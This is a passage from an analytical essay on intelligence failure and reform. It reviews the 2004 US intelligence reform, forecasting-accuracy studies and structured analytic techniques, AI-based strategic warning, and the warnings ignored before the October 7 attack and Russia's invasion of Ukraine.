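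- It created a director of national intelligence with considerable power over the budgets and staff of all the agencies, and separated this job from running the CIA.
- It provided for a manager to develop ways of sharing information across the government.
- It gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts could combine intelligence from different agencies.
- It encouraged language training and closer cooperation between foreign and domestic intelligence.
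- It required the new director to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies considered alternatives to their main conclusions.

Its passage shows that the obstacles Zegart described can be overcome, but this took a catastrophe, a public campaign by the commissioners and a close presidential election.

Elbridge Colby, who had worked in the new director's office, assessed the changes for the Hoover Institution in 2007. He thought the commissioners had drafted their recommendations in a hurry, and that the recommendations did not follow from their own account of the attacks. But he reported some real improvements. The president's daily intelligence briefing now included work from agencies other than the CIA. The counterterrorism centre had reduced duplication while increasing serious competition between analysts, the opposite of what Betts expected from such centres.

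Colby still worried that after another failure the director, who would answer personally for what the president read, might insist on cautious judgements that every agency could accept. Overall, he thought reform might realistically improve intelligence by 5 to 10 per cent, which he considered a very large gain given how much intelligence costs and how much depends on it. He did not say how to measure the gain, so the figure is an informed guess by someone who had worked within the new system.

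Later assessments have also been fairly favourable. Twenty years after the attacks, the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again* described the changes as the largest restructuring of American intelligence since 1947. It credited closer integration of intelligence with military operations for "stunning counterterrorism successes", including the operation against bin Laden. That operation found a known enemy, which is different from foreseeing an attack. The article also warned that the agencies had to adapt again, to new technology.

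In December 2024, for the act's twentieth anniversary, the CIA's journal published *Intelligence Reform: If We Did Not Do It Then, We'd Have to Do It Now*, by Stephen Hadley and Michael Allen. Hadley had been President Bush's deputy national security adviser when the act passed, so he was judging his own administration's reform. His opinion, like Colby's, is valuable because of his experience but is not independent.

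### Cycles of centralisation

The act was the latest in a long series of reorganisations. Hastedt's *Intelligence Failure and Terrorism* (1988) described a cycle in which the government centralises its intelligence after a disappointment. Competition between agencies and the wish to hear every point of view then gradually weaken central control, until another disappointment restarts the cycle. Presidents Nixon, Ford, Carter and Reagan all reorganised American intelligence between 1971 and the early 1980s.

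Each change to how the United States wrote its national estimates dealt with a real problem but brought back part of an earlier one. From 1950, a board of senior analysts in the Office of National Estimates took collective responsibility for the estimates. Critics thought the board had become too insulated from policymakers, and under Nixon individual officers replaced it. The board's defenders feared that an officer working alone would be more likely to tell leaders what they wanted to hear, so under Carter the officers gained a council to support them.

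This pattern fits Betts's argument that reforms lose their force, but it does not show that reforms achieve nothing. A government that alternates between central control and competition may be correcting whichever fault has become worse, or it may be changing the organisation too often for any arrangement to work. Hastedt's history is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because it describes changes in structure without measuring how accurate the estimates were.

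Some faults persisted through all the changes. On 23 October 1983 a man drove a truck bomb into the barracks of American marines in Beirut and killed 241 people. Investigators found that an FBI report on the bombing of the American embassy there six months earlier had never entered the channels that the CIA and other agencies used. The marines had received descriptions of at least 100 possible car bombs since June but had no analysts who specialised in terrorism. The Defense Department's inquiry recommended a centre to combine intelligence from all sources for commanders in dangerous places.

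The similarity to 2001 supports Zegart's claim that problems with sharing information had lasted for decades. But Hastedt did not think better organisation would have made the main difference in Beirut. He put more weight on commanders who did not act on the warnings, and on a policy that kept the marines in an exposed position after people stopped regarding them as neutral.

### Israel after 1973

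Israel set up a commission under the judge Shimon Agranat after the surprise attack of October 1973. In Barnea's view, its most important recommendation was that the prime minister should have an intelligence adviser with a small staff, independent of the army. Military intelligence had dominated the national assessment before the war, and the adviser would give the prime minister a second opinion. Another commission had proposed much the same thing in 1963.

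The government appointed Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, to the post. He resigned after a year, complaining that he lacked resources and that the agencies would not cooperate. Nobody has held the post since. A parliamentary committee under Yuval Steinitz, set up after the 2003 Iraq war, later recommended a unit in the prime minister's office to combine the agencies' assessments, and a law defining what each agency should do. According to Barnea, the government adopted neither.

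Both inquiries wanted an independent assessment close to the prime minister, although they were responding to opposite errors. Israeli intelligence missed a real threat in 1973 and overestimated Iraq's weapons in 2003.

Israel carried out some of the recommended changes after 1973, even apart from Harkabi's appointment. Barnea therefore goes too far in saying that it carried out none after either failure. The Foreign Ministry built up its research department and the Mossad expanded its own analysis, which ended military intelligence's monopoly on assessment. Military intelligence also created a small unit to argue against its prevailing views. Israel had both pluralism and devil's advocacy when Hamas surprised it in October 2023.

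Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* gives a reason to doubt such reforms by pairing the Israeli proposals with existing American bodies, as follows.

| Proposal for Israel | American counterpart |
|---|---|
| An intelligence adviser to the prime minister | Director of central intelligence |
| A stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry | Bureau of Intelligence and Research in the State Department |
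| More autonomy for civilian intelligence | CIA |
| New rules for passing on raw intelligence | Arrangements for distributing the National Security Agency's intercepts |
| A reorganisation of military intelligence | Defense Intelligence Agency, dating from 1961 |
| A central unit to evaluate intelligence | Office of National Estimates |

The United States was surprised too, so such bodies cannot guarantee warning, though they might make it more likely. The American case was also an imperfect test. The United States was replacing the Office of National Estimates in the same year, and it exchanged intelligence with Israel, so a mistaken Israeli assessment could influence the American one.

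### Whether reform has really been tried

Barnea says that the United States has made dozens of significant intelligence reforms since 1947 and adapts without waiting for failures. Zegart says that the government ignored most of the reform proposals it received in the decade before its worst failure. They differ partly because Barnea counts reforms that ended in a presidential directive, while Zegart argues that directives often did little to change what agencies did.

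This ambiguity makes either theory easy to defend. Reformers can say that Israel never tried an independent adviser, because Harkabi had neither the resources nor the cooperation he needed, while sceptics can say that it did try one and that the agencies defeated him as they would defeat his successor. If reformers excuse every failed reform as incomplete, no evidence of failure can count against their theory, and sceptics have a similar problem if they dismiss every success as luck.

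The claim that reform works can be tested if reformers say in advance what powers and resources a new body needs, how many years it needs to become effective, and which kind of failure it should make rarer. If a government provided the powers, resources and time, and failures of that kind continued at the same rate, this would be evidence against the reform. Other kinds of failure would not count against it. For example, better information sharing could have done little about the 2002 estimate of Iraqi weapons, because most of the agencies already agreed on it.

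The same applies to resistance within the agencies. If reformers say that an adviser will succeed once he has a legal right to see every report, and the agencies still exclude him after the law changes, the reformers should accept that their remedy has failed rather than demand another power they had not mentioned before.

Even with clear predictions, it would take a very long time to judge a reform by counting major failures. Suppose that a country suffers one major failure every ten years on average, and that a reform halves this rate. Over the next twenty years, the expected number of failures falls from two to one. If failures occur at random, the chance of seeing no more than one is 74 per cent with the reform and 41 per cent without it. Such a record would be weak evidence that the reform worked, because it is less than twice as likely with the reform as without it. The same applies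 to the twenty years since the American act.

Researchers could learn more from events that happen often. The CIA took nineteen months to put al-Mihdhar on the watch list, and researchers could measure how long agencies take to list other suspects. They could also measure how often one agency receives a report that another holds, and how many officers have worked outside their own agency. Comparing these figures before and after a reform would show whether it had changed how the agencies work. The comparison would not show how many attacks the reform had prevented, but if the delays were as long as before, researchers could conclude that the reform had failed without waiting for another attack.

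## What has been measured about improving analysis

Intelligence services make forecasts far more often than they suffer major failures, and researchers can check whether the forecasts came true, but few services have tracked their own accuracy. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, explain that analysts seldom state probabilities as numbers, services do not routinely record outcomes, and some officials may fear the results of measuring accuracy.

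### Scoring a forecast

Suppose an analyst estimates a 50 per cent chance of a coup in each of four countries, and two of them then have one. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities she stated match how often coups happened. But they have no discrimination, the forecasters' term for discriminability, because they don't separate the dangerous countries from the safe ones. A colleague who said 80 per cent for the two countries that had coups and 20 per cent for the others discriminates perfectly, but his calibration is worse than hers because he was underconfident.

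The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared gap between a forecaster's stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The first analyst was off by 0.5 each time and scores 0.25. Her colleague was off by 0.2 each time and scores 0.04.

### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian strategic intelligence unit made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts, and outside experts recorded what happened.

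If any probability above 50 per cent counts as a prediction that the event would happen, the analysts were right 94 per cent of the time. Their Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.074. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.24. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague for a clear verdict, but including them as partly right or undecided raised the score only to 0.090.

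The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple rule could correct most of it by making each forecast more extreme, for example by changing 75 per cent to 90. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They fitted the rule to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably improve new forecasts less. The rule also changed every 10 per cent forecast to zero, which would be dangerous in warning of attack, where a 10 per cent chance can justify an alert.

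Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had earlier found that political experts forecast poorly. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) replied in *Judging political judgment* that many of those experts had forecast five years ahead or more, while 59 per cent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than six months. More than half the Canadian forecasts were both nearly certain and correct, so the questions may have been easy. Mandel and Barnes had asked experts to rate the difficulty, but only afterwards, when a crisis that passed quietly can look as if it was never dangerous.

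A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 were clear enough to score. The forecasts were again very accurate, and the reports' key judgements were as accurate as the rest. This is evidence against the idea that easy topics explain the result. Both studies suggest that analysts can forecast well over a few months, but neither tested a way to improve their forecasting.

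### Training, teams and selection

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, held four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions such as whether the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, would leave office before 1 January 2012. Tetlock and Mellers's group, the Good Judgment Project, won and used the tournaments to run experiments.

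*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions. More than 2,000 volunteers started the first year. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and to receive training or none. Training in probability took about 45 minutes and taught people to begin with how often similar events happen, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared information and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. For the second year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, about the top 2 per cent, into five teams of "superforecasters".

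The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when in a question's life people made their forecasts. The tournament's scale ran from 0 to 2, so the figures are halved to match the Canadian ones.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
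| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the score of people working alone by about 8 per cent, and teamwork lowered it by 18 per cent. Random assignment makes it likely that training and teamwork caused these gains. The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain, because the researchers chose them for their skill and also let them work with other skilled people. Luck alone does not explain it, since lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) found no such decline in two successive years.

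Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained people working alone were in the last week. An intelligence service that selected such forecasters might gain weeks to act.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training through all four tournaments. The training never took more than an hour, and it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent each year. The tournaments provide the measure of training that Betts said he lacked, because researchers assigned the training at random and scored the forecasts. Training, teamwork and selection improved discrimination as well as calibration, which shows that reducing one kind of error does not always increase another.

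Selection may offer more than training. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Tetlock and colleagues (2015) studied 743 of the participants and found their skill surprisingly consistent over time. The more accurate forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds. However, intelligence services already select their staff, so they might gain less from selection than a tournament open to any graduate who volunteers.

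It is also unclear whether forecasting contests are more accurate than ordinary intelligence work. The American agencies ran a prediction market, in which the price of a bet serves as a forecast, and Stastny and Lehner (2018) concluded that it was more accurate than intelligence reports. To compare the two, they had analysts read the reports and estimate the probabilities the text implied. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, Mandel (2019) replied that these analysts' personal forecasts were as accurate as the market's, and slightly more accurate once they had read the reports. Their estimates of what the reports implied also closely followed their own opinions. The market may therefore have seemed more accurate than the reports because the analysts' estimates misrepresented them.

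### Tests of structured techniques

After the failures of 2001 and 2003, intelligence services put more faith in structured analytic techniques, which break an analyst's reasoning into explicit steps. The American reform act of 2004 made their use compulsory. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA designed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst proceeds as follows:

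1. List the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side.
2. Rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation.
3. Remove evidence that does not help to distinguish between the explanations.
4. Add up the evidence against each explanation, and rank first the one with the least against it.
5. Check whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful items, and note what future events would change it.

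In the fourth step, analysts ignore evidence in favour of an explanation. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give an example in which the technique ranks an explanation with almost no support and one mild objection above one with four pieces of strong support and one strong objection.

They also tested the technique on 50 British analysts, half of whom, chosen at random, had been trained in it and had to use it. The analysts judged how likely a fictional detainee was to belong to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in each. The researchers compared these answers with the correct probabilities, which they could calculate. Analysts who used the technique were off by 0.26 on average, and the others by 0.21. Random answers would have been off by 0.33. The difference between the groups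 could easily be chance, but plausible effects ranged from 0.02 in the technique's favour to 0.11 against it, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely.

The technique helped analysts see which characteristics were most informative, but it did not improve their probabilities. In both groups, the probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100 per cent. Scaling them to total 100 per cent cut the average error by 35 per cent, and then averaging all 50 analysts' answers brought the total reduction to 61 per cent. Averaging random numbers reduces error in a similar way, because it removes extreme answers. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, which it could not do for random numbers.

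The trial did not clearly isolate the effect of the grid. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that 80 per cent of the untrained analysts drew up a similar grid unprompted. Most of the trained ones ignored the instruction to count only contrary evidence. The task also left out much of what makes intelligence work hard, since it supplied exact figures and assumed that the detainee had told the truth.

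Dhami and colleagues then tested the layout on 161 university students and staff. Heuer's version, which puts the explanations in columns, did not reduce confirmation bias compared with ordinary text, but putting them in rows did. Most of the 62 Dutch military analysts in a separate study showed no confirmation bias, so the bias may be less common than the technique's designers supposed.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock had made a broader criticism in 2018. Dhami and colleagues summarise the critics as saying that the techniques do not draw on the relevant psychology, that hardly anyone has tested them rigorously, and that they may push analysts from one bias into its opposite. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Tetlock argue that warning analysts only against overconfidence can make them underconfident. The Canadian analysts were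 already too cautious, so such a warning would have made their forecasts worse. Mandel and Tetlock add that training neglects the more basic problem that analysts interpret the same data differently. Averaging several judgements reduces this kind of error, but having one analyst fill in a grid does not.

Supporters of structured techniques reply that accuracy is not the only aim. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that even if the techniques improve accuracy only modestly, they leave a record that others can review and reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgement. The record is an advantage because a service cannot learn from an error without knowing how the analyst reached her conclusion. The claim about catastrophic misjudgements is much harder to check because they are rare.

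Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, agree that the techniques have had little systematic evaluation. Their pilot study relied on interviews with analysts and a qualitative review, which can show whether people find a technique useful but not whether it makes them more accurate. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose combining the techniques with forecasting methods. If analysts ended each exercise with a numerical forecast, their agency could at least score the forecast's accuracy.

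### Judging reports and results

American agencies grade their reports, but seldom for accuracy. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025), of Brunel University in London, compares three ways to judge a report: whether it met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it affected a decision. He concludes that none is perfect.

Each year, graders in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence score a random sample of reports from 0 to 3 on standards such as describing sources, explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. Accuracy is also one of the standards, but the graders usually leave it out because it is hard to judge. A high score may therefore mean that a report is clear and well argued, which is useful, but the report can still be wrong. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes a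 study by Marcoci and colleagues, which found that single graders were unreliable even on standards other than accuracy, and that dependable scores required a group of at least three.

In the 1950s the CIA's Office of National Estimates tried to work out how often its judgements had been right. Abbot Smith, who later led the office, wrote that he had once thought this could be done: "I tried it, and it proved to be impossible". Some judgements were too vague to check, and for others nobody could find out what a foreign government had decided. The Canadian studies got further largely because the analysts had stated probabilities, although many of their forecasts were still unclear.

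It is harder still to tell whether a report affected a decision, because leaders hear from many people and rarely say what persuaded them. Battles allow a rough test because they have winners and losers. A 2018 statistical analysis compared the effects of tactical intelligence and military capabilities on success in battle. Strong intelligence significantly improved results, but much less consistently than military capabilities did. The analysis presents this as support for the inevitability thesis, because tactical intelligence was unreliable even though it suffers less than strategic intelligence from the bureaucratic problems that most reforms target.

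The finding fits Betts's view that some difficulties are inherent in intelligence work, but it is weaker evidence about reform. Intelligence may have an uneven effect because it is often wrong, or because commanders sometimes cannot use it even when it is right. A service whose help is uneven can still become more helpful on average, and comparing intelligence with tanks and ships cannot show whether reform achieves this.

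### Machines as forecasters

Artificial intelligence might help because it can read far more than analysts can. For *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint report by an American think tank and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) examined the systems available early that year and found none that could consistently predict international crises with high accuracy. But they expected the technology to change fast.

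A system from the company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the US military's Raven Sentry reportedly predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. One correct prediction is weak evidence that a system works unless its false alarms are also counted. Raven Sentry could be tested better because Taliban attacks were frequent enough to provide many hits, misses and false alarms.

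The report identifies two main obstacles, neither of which a faster computer removes. Wars and coups are rare, and researchers have recorded them inconsistently, so a model has few good examples to learn from. Events can also depend on one person's decision, as when a fruit seller set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring.

Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that Britain and the United States build a warning system in three phases. The two countries would first agree on common standards for data about conflicts, then develop several models whose results analysts could compare, and finally build a simulation that they could run thousands of times to see how wars might start. A simulation can reveal consequences that its designers had not thought of, but running it many times does not correct a false assumption. A simulation built on General Zeira's belief that Egypt would not attack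 without air superiority would have predicted peace in October 1973.

The report's more modest suggestions seem more promising. Software could track indicators of conflict in countries that intelligence services mostly ignore, and could set out possible outcomes soon after a shock. Grabo's method often has gaps where nobody is looking, and software could fill some of them cheaply. The software's builders would need to test it on events that have not happened yet, as the tournaments did with people, because a model tested on past crises may have learned from its training data how they ended.

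### Questions nobody asked

In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions since 1947. It judged 25 correct, three wrong and eight "not yet proved incorrect". But Riehle recounts that the committee had completely missed the Berlin Blockade of 1948 and the North Korean attack of 1950. These failures didn't lower its score because it had made no forecasts of either event that could be marked wrong.

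Forecasting tournaments have the same limitation. Their organisers write the questions, so the forecasters already know what to think about. Anyone asked in the summer of 2001 whether terrorists would fly airliners into American buildings would already have had a large part of the warning. The tournaments measure how well people answer the questions they are given, but a surprise attack often succeeds because nobody has asked the relevant question.

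Scored forecasts also tend to be about events that are far from rare. The breakdown of the Canadian score implies that the events happened either about 40 or about 60 per cent of the time. When an event is very rare, a useful warning barely improves the Brier score. In the earlier example, an enemy prepares an attack in one week out of 500. A forecaster who always says there is no chance of an attack scores 0.0020. Another, who gives a 10 per cent chance in ten of the weeks, including the right one, and zero in all the others, scores 0.0018, which is only slightly better. Yet only the second forecaster's warnings would justify an alert, if the alert would avert a loss more than ten times its cost. Tetlock and Mellers acknowledge this problem with the example of analysts who are wrong only once, but about World War III.

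An intelligence service can work around part of this by scoring forecasts of the steps that come before an attack, such as whether an army will call up reservists or send its advisers' families home. These steps happen more often than attacks, so analysts would get regular feedback on the kind of judgement that warning requires. To find the questions it failed to ask, the service would have to start from events, for example by listing the major ones of the past few years and checking which of them any analyst had assessed beforehand. This is how the British reviewers noticed that Berlin and Korea were missing.

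## Warnings that were given and not acted on

When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence had held a version of the plan since April 2022. Officers had read it but did not believe it, so better forecasting questions would have been of little use to them. American and British intelligence predicted Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but several governments that heard the warning doubted it. Both cases raise the question of whether reform can change how people respond to the warnings they receive.

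### From the plan to the attack

In *Bringing Politics Back In*, Janice Gross Stein, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, reconstructs the events largely from Israeli press reports. Hamas, which governed the Gaza Strip, drew up the plan in October 2021. Unit 8200, the part of Israeli military intelligence that intercepts communications, obtained it six months later, and the Israelis called it "Jericho Walls". Hamas intended to fire rockets, use drones to knock out the cameras and automated machine guns on the border fence, and send gunmen on paragliders and motorcycles to seize outposts and villages and take hostages. The plan had no date, but intelligence officers understood that Hamas would choose a Saturday or a Jewish holiday, when fewer soldiers guarded the border.

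The heads of military intelligence, Unit 8200, the army's Southern Command and its Gaza Division received a briefing on the plan. Intelligence leaders decided that Hamas could not carry out anything so ambitious. Commanders later claimed to have sent a report to the offices of the chief of staff, the defence minister and the prime minister, but it never reached any of the three.

Israeli officers also believed that Hamas would not attack because it feared Israel's response. Their main evidence was that Hamas had stayed out of the fighting when Israel clashed with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. Because of this belief, military intelligence concentrated on Hamas's rockets and largely stopped collecting information about the intentions of its battalion and brigade commanders, which might have shown that the belief was wrong. Only three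 junior staff remained in the department that was supposed to warn of an invasion.

Young women soldiers serving as border lookouts reported that Hamas was behaving differently. It was flying drones near the fence once or twice a day, and was practising drone strikes on a replica it had built of an Israeli observation post. Shortly before the attack, one lookout wrote to her superior that Hamas was rehearsing Jericho Walls. She thought the army would probably not get enough warning to prevent an attack, and should plan now to limit the damage. Senior intelligence officers dismissed the lookouts' reports.

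On 19 September 2023 intelligence officers in the Gaza Division distributed a report describing Hamas units practising raids on mock outposts and learning how to hold captives. Intelligence officials were still convinced that there was "no chance" of a significant ground attack.

Some officers in Southern Command expected a limited raid around the Day of Atonement, on 24 and 25 September. The army sent extra infantry battalions to the border, alerted the air force and called up reserve intelligence officers. When no attack came, commanders became more confident that Hamas was afraid of them, and the army withdrew the extra forces. As with the alert of May 1973, nobody could tell whether the alarm had been false or the reinforcements had made the enemy wait. One officer thought Hamas had waited, which would have been a reason to keep the reinforcements in place.

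At about 11 p.m. on 6 October a young intelligence officer found signs that a Hamas commander was preparing a raid across the border. Senior officers discussed the signs by telephone at midnight and concluded that the activity was an exercise. Hamas then activated hundreds of mobile phones with Israeli SIM cards, but it had activated such cards before without attacking. A second discussion, at about 3 a.m., included the head of the Shin Bet and an official from the prime minister's office. The officers sent a small team trained to deal with limited incursions and put two other units on alert, but nobody told the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

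One of Unit 8200's technical systems was also out of order from 11 p.m. until 5 a.m. The unit's commander says he reported the fault, but his superiors did not receive the report. They may therefore have been reassured that nothing was coming from the system.

The attack began at 6:29 a.m. Israel had about a dozen tanks and 400 combat soldiers on the Gaza border. Several thousand attackers crossed it in more than 100 places, killed about 1,200 people and abducted more than 250.

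### Three explanations

The psychological explanation is that people explain away evidence against their beliefs. Israeli commanders had an innocent explanation for every report, and they trusted the fence, which was about 40 miles long and had cost over a billion dollars. When asked what would happen if Hamas broke through in force, the head of Southern Command reportedly replied that there was "no such scenario". In a 2016 simulation, a few dozen Hamas fighters had breached an earlier fence, but the army apparently never tested the new one. Stein accepts this explanation but finds it incomplete, because psychology can explain how people protect a belief but not which of their beliefs they will protect.

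The organisational explanation is that rank and poor communication stopped warnings from reaching people who could act. The lookouts were junior, and some of their superiors belittled them. The plan and the report of the technical fault were both lost on the way up the chain of command. But Stein does not think the reduction in intelligence collection was an ordinary organisational mistake, because officers made it deliberately, believing Hamas was deterred.

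She also points to the priorities of political leaders. In December 2022 Netanyahu formed a coalition with two far-right parties whose main aim was to expand Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Believing that Gaza would stay quiet suited them, so they had no reason to challenge officers who said it would. On the morning of the attack, the army had 21 or 22 battalions in the West Bank and four or five on the border with Lebanon.

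Netanyahu did receive more general warnings. In March 2023 the head of research in military intelligence, Amit Sa'ar, wrote to him that Israel's internal conflict over judicial reform was encouraging Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas to attack. Sa'ar wrote again in July, and a week later the head of the Shin Bet told Netanyahu that war was coming. Netanyahu called the warnings exaggerated and regarded them as interference in politics. He let the intelligence chiefs know that he expected detailed information with any future warning of war. Stein concludes that technical or organisational changes cannot fix the political causes of surprise.

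She has good evidence that Netanyahu discounted the general warnings, but weaker evidence that a different government would have avoided the surprise. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* reports that officers in Unit 8200 dismissed the Jericho Walls plan about 14 months before the attack. Netanyahu's coalition had not yet taken office, and a prime minister who had never seen the plan could not have questioned the officers' judgement of it.

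In 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, and defence minister, Moshe Dayan, repeatedly asked their intelligence chief, Zeira, how sure he was, and Israel was still surprised. Stein attributes this to Zeira's false assurance about the telephone taps. If she is right, searching questions from leaders help only when the answers are honest, and an organisation can make honest answers more likely.

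The army's Northern Command is further evidence that organisation matters. Officers there often discussed their disagreements with military intelligence about Hezbollah's intentions, while in the south "everyone toed the same line". Both commands served the same government, so a more open culture was possible under it. Stein herself thinks that a less hierarchical army might have sent more troops to the Gaza border as a precaution and suffered less. Organisational reform can therefore reduce the harm from a surprise even if the leaders' priorities stay the same.

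Gat doubts that any of these faults explains the surprise. He argues in a book review, INSS's *What explains the October 7 surprise?*, that the evidence was ambiguous. Every army keeps plans it may never use, and officers could reasonably take the training and the threats as routine. He is right that hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were. But he also writes that perhaps the most important single cause of the disaster was the commanders' decision not to raise the alert level in the last hours, which they made to avoid exposing secret sources. That was a choice about how to respond, and the army could have had a different policy.

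### What inquiries have found since

The Israeli army concluded its own inquiries into the 7 October attack on 4 October 2026. According to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026), the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said that the army had "failed catastrophically". His main lessons were that the army must be larger and must base its strategy on readiness for a surprise war. He also honoured a warrant officer in Unit 8200, identified only as V., who had warned that Hamas was ready for a large surprise assault. Because it is easy to reward someone who proved right, officers will learn more about whether dissent is safe from how the army treats the next one whose warning proves wrong.

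Others who have examined the attack emphasise similar faults. According to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Roni Numa, a reserve general assigned to investigate the failures, blamed reliance on technology. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, finds that groupthink, contempt for the enemy and overconfidence in technology preceded the attacks of both 1973 and 2023. In JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*, a retired lieutenant colonel in military intelligence describes a preventable chain of intelligence, military and political failures.

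*Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack* (Benson, 2026) reports that the army's investigators did not examine political leaders' decisions. Their findings therefore cannot show how much the political failures mattered. A state commission of inquiry could examine those decisions, since it can summon witnesses and the judiciary chooses its members. Netanyahu refused to set one up, arguing that it would be biased, and proposed a committee of political appointees instead.

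In November 2026, after an election gave his opponents a majority, parliament voted 65 to 50 to advance a bill for a state commission. The bill must pass three more votes (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Knesset advances bill to create Oct. 7 inquiry commission*, 2026). According to Karmel's *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*, the commission would examine events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to January 2026 and publish an interim report within a year of its establishment.

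An inquiry could also look into a disputed warning from Egypt. Soon after the attack, Egyptian officials said that their intelligence chief, Abbas Kamel, had telephoned Netanyahu ten days beforehand to warn him of "a terrible operation". Netanyahu's office denied it. Anews' *Netanyahu blocking inquiry into Oct. 7 events, says former Israeli intelligence officer* (2026) relays two newer press reports. According to one, Kamel secretly visited Israel 11 days before the attack. In the other, unnamed security officials said that Netanyahu had received warnings and not shared them with his intelligence agencies. If the second report is true, it would considerably strengthen Stein's argument, because the analysts would have lacked a warning that the prime minister had.

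### The warning about Ukraine

American intelligence had much better evidence about Russia than Israel had about Hamas. Gat, drawing on a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, reports that by late 2021 the United States had information from "inside the Kremlin" about the decision to invade, which even the Russian foreign minister apparently did not know about yet. American and British services warned their own governments about three months before the invasion. Russia then moved large forces towards the border, and by 19 February 2022, five days before it attacked, it was setting up field hospitals there.

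The French and German governments were still not convinced that Russia would invade Ukraine. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had a difficult journey out by land. Despite repeated American warnings, the Ukrainian government refused to believe until almost the last moment that Russia meant to invade.

Paris and Berlin doubted the American warnings partly because of the false alarm over Iraqi weapons twenty years earlier. *Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) adds that the fall of Kabul had also surprised the Americans a few months before the warnings. A French insider said that people considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation". It was reasonable for the French and Germans to give less weight to a secret source they could not check, but they did not have to rely on that source alone. Russian troops near the border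 were consistent with a bluff, but field hospitals are less useful to a government that is only bluffing.

The structure of European governments may also make them harder to warn. *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020) explains that European intelligence services are relatively small, and that much of what a government knows about a threat comes from diplomats and other officials. Coalition partners often divide the main offices, so whoever gives a warning may have to persuade several leaders who disagree. The paper recommends that any inquiry ask who was surprised, in what way and when. For Ukraine, the answers differ between European governments.

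### Degrees of success

Ikani grades a warning on three separate dimensions, with five grades for each, because a warning can succeed in some respects and fail in others. The analytical dimension covers whether the service understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension covers whether the warning reached the people who could act, and the political dimension covers whether those people took it seriously.

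| Grade | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Accurate | Leaders receive a clear warning | Leaders accept it and consider action in time |
| Near success | Minor errors | Short delays that leave time to act | Some uncertainty, but good options remain |
| Moderate success or failure | Incomplete or partly wrong | Delays or confusion limit the options | Bias limits the response, but leaders do something |
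| Significant failure | Vague or inaccurate | Too late for many of the options | Leaders do little |
| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | The warning does not reach leaders in time | Leaders respond late or not at all |

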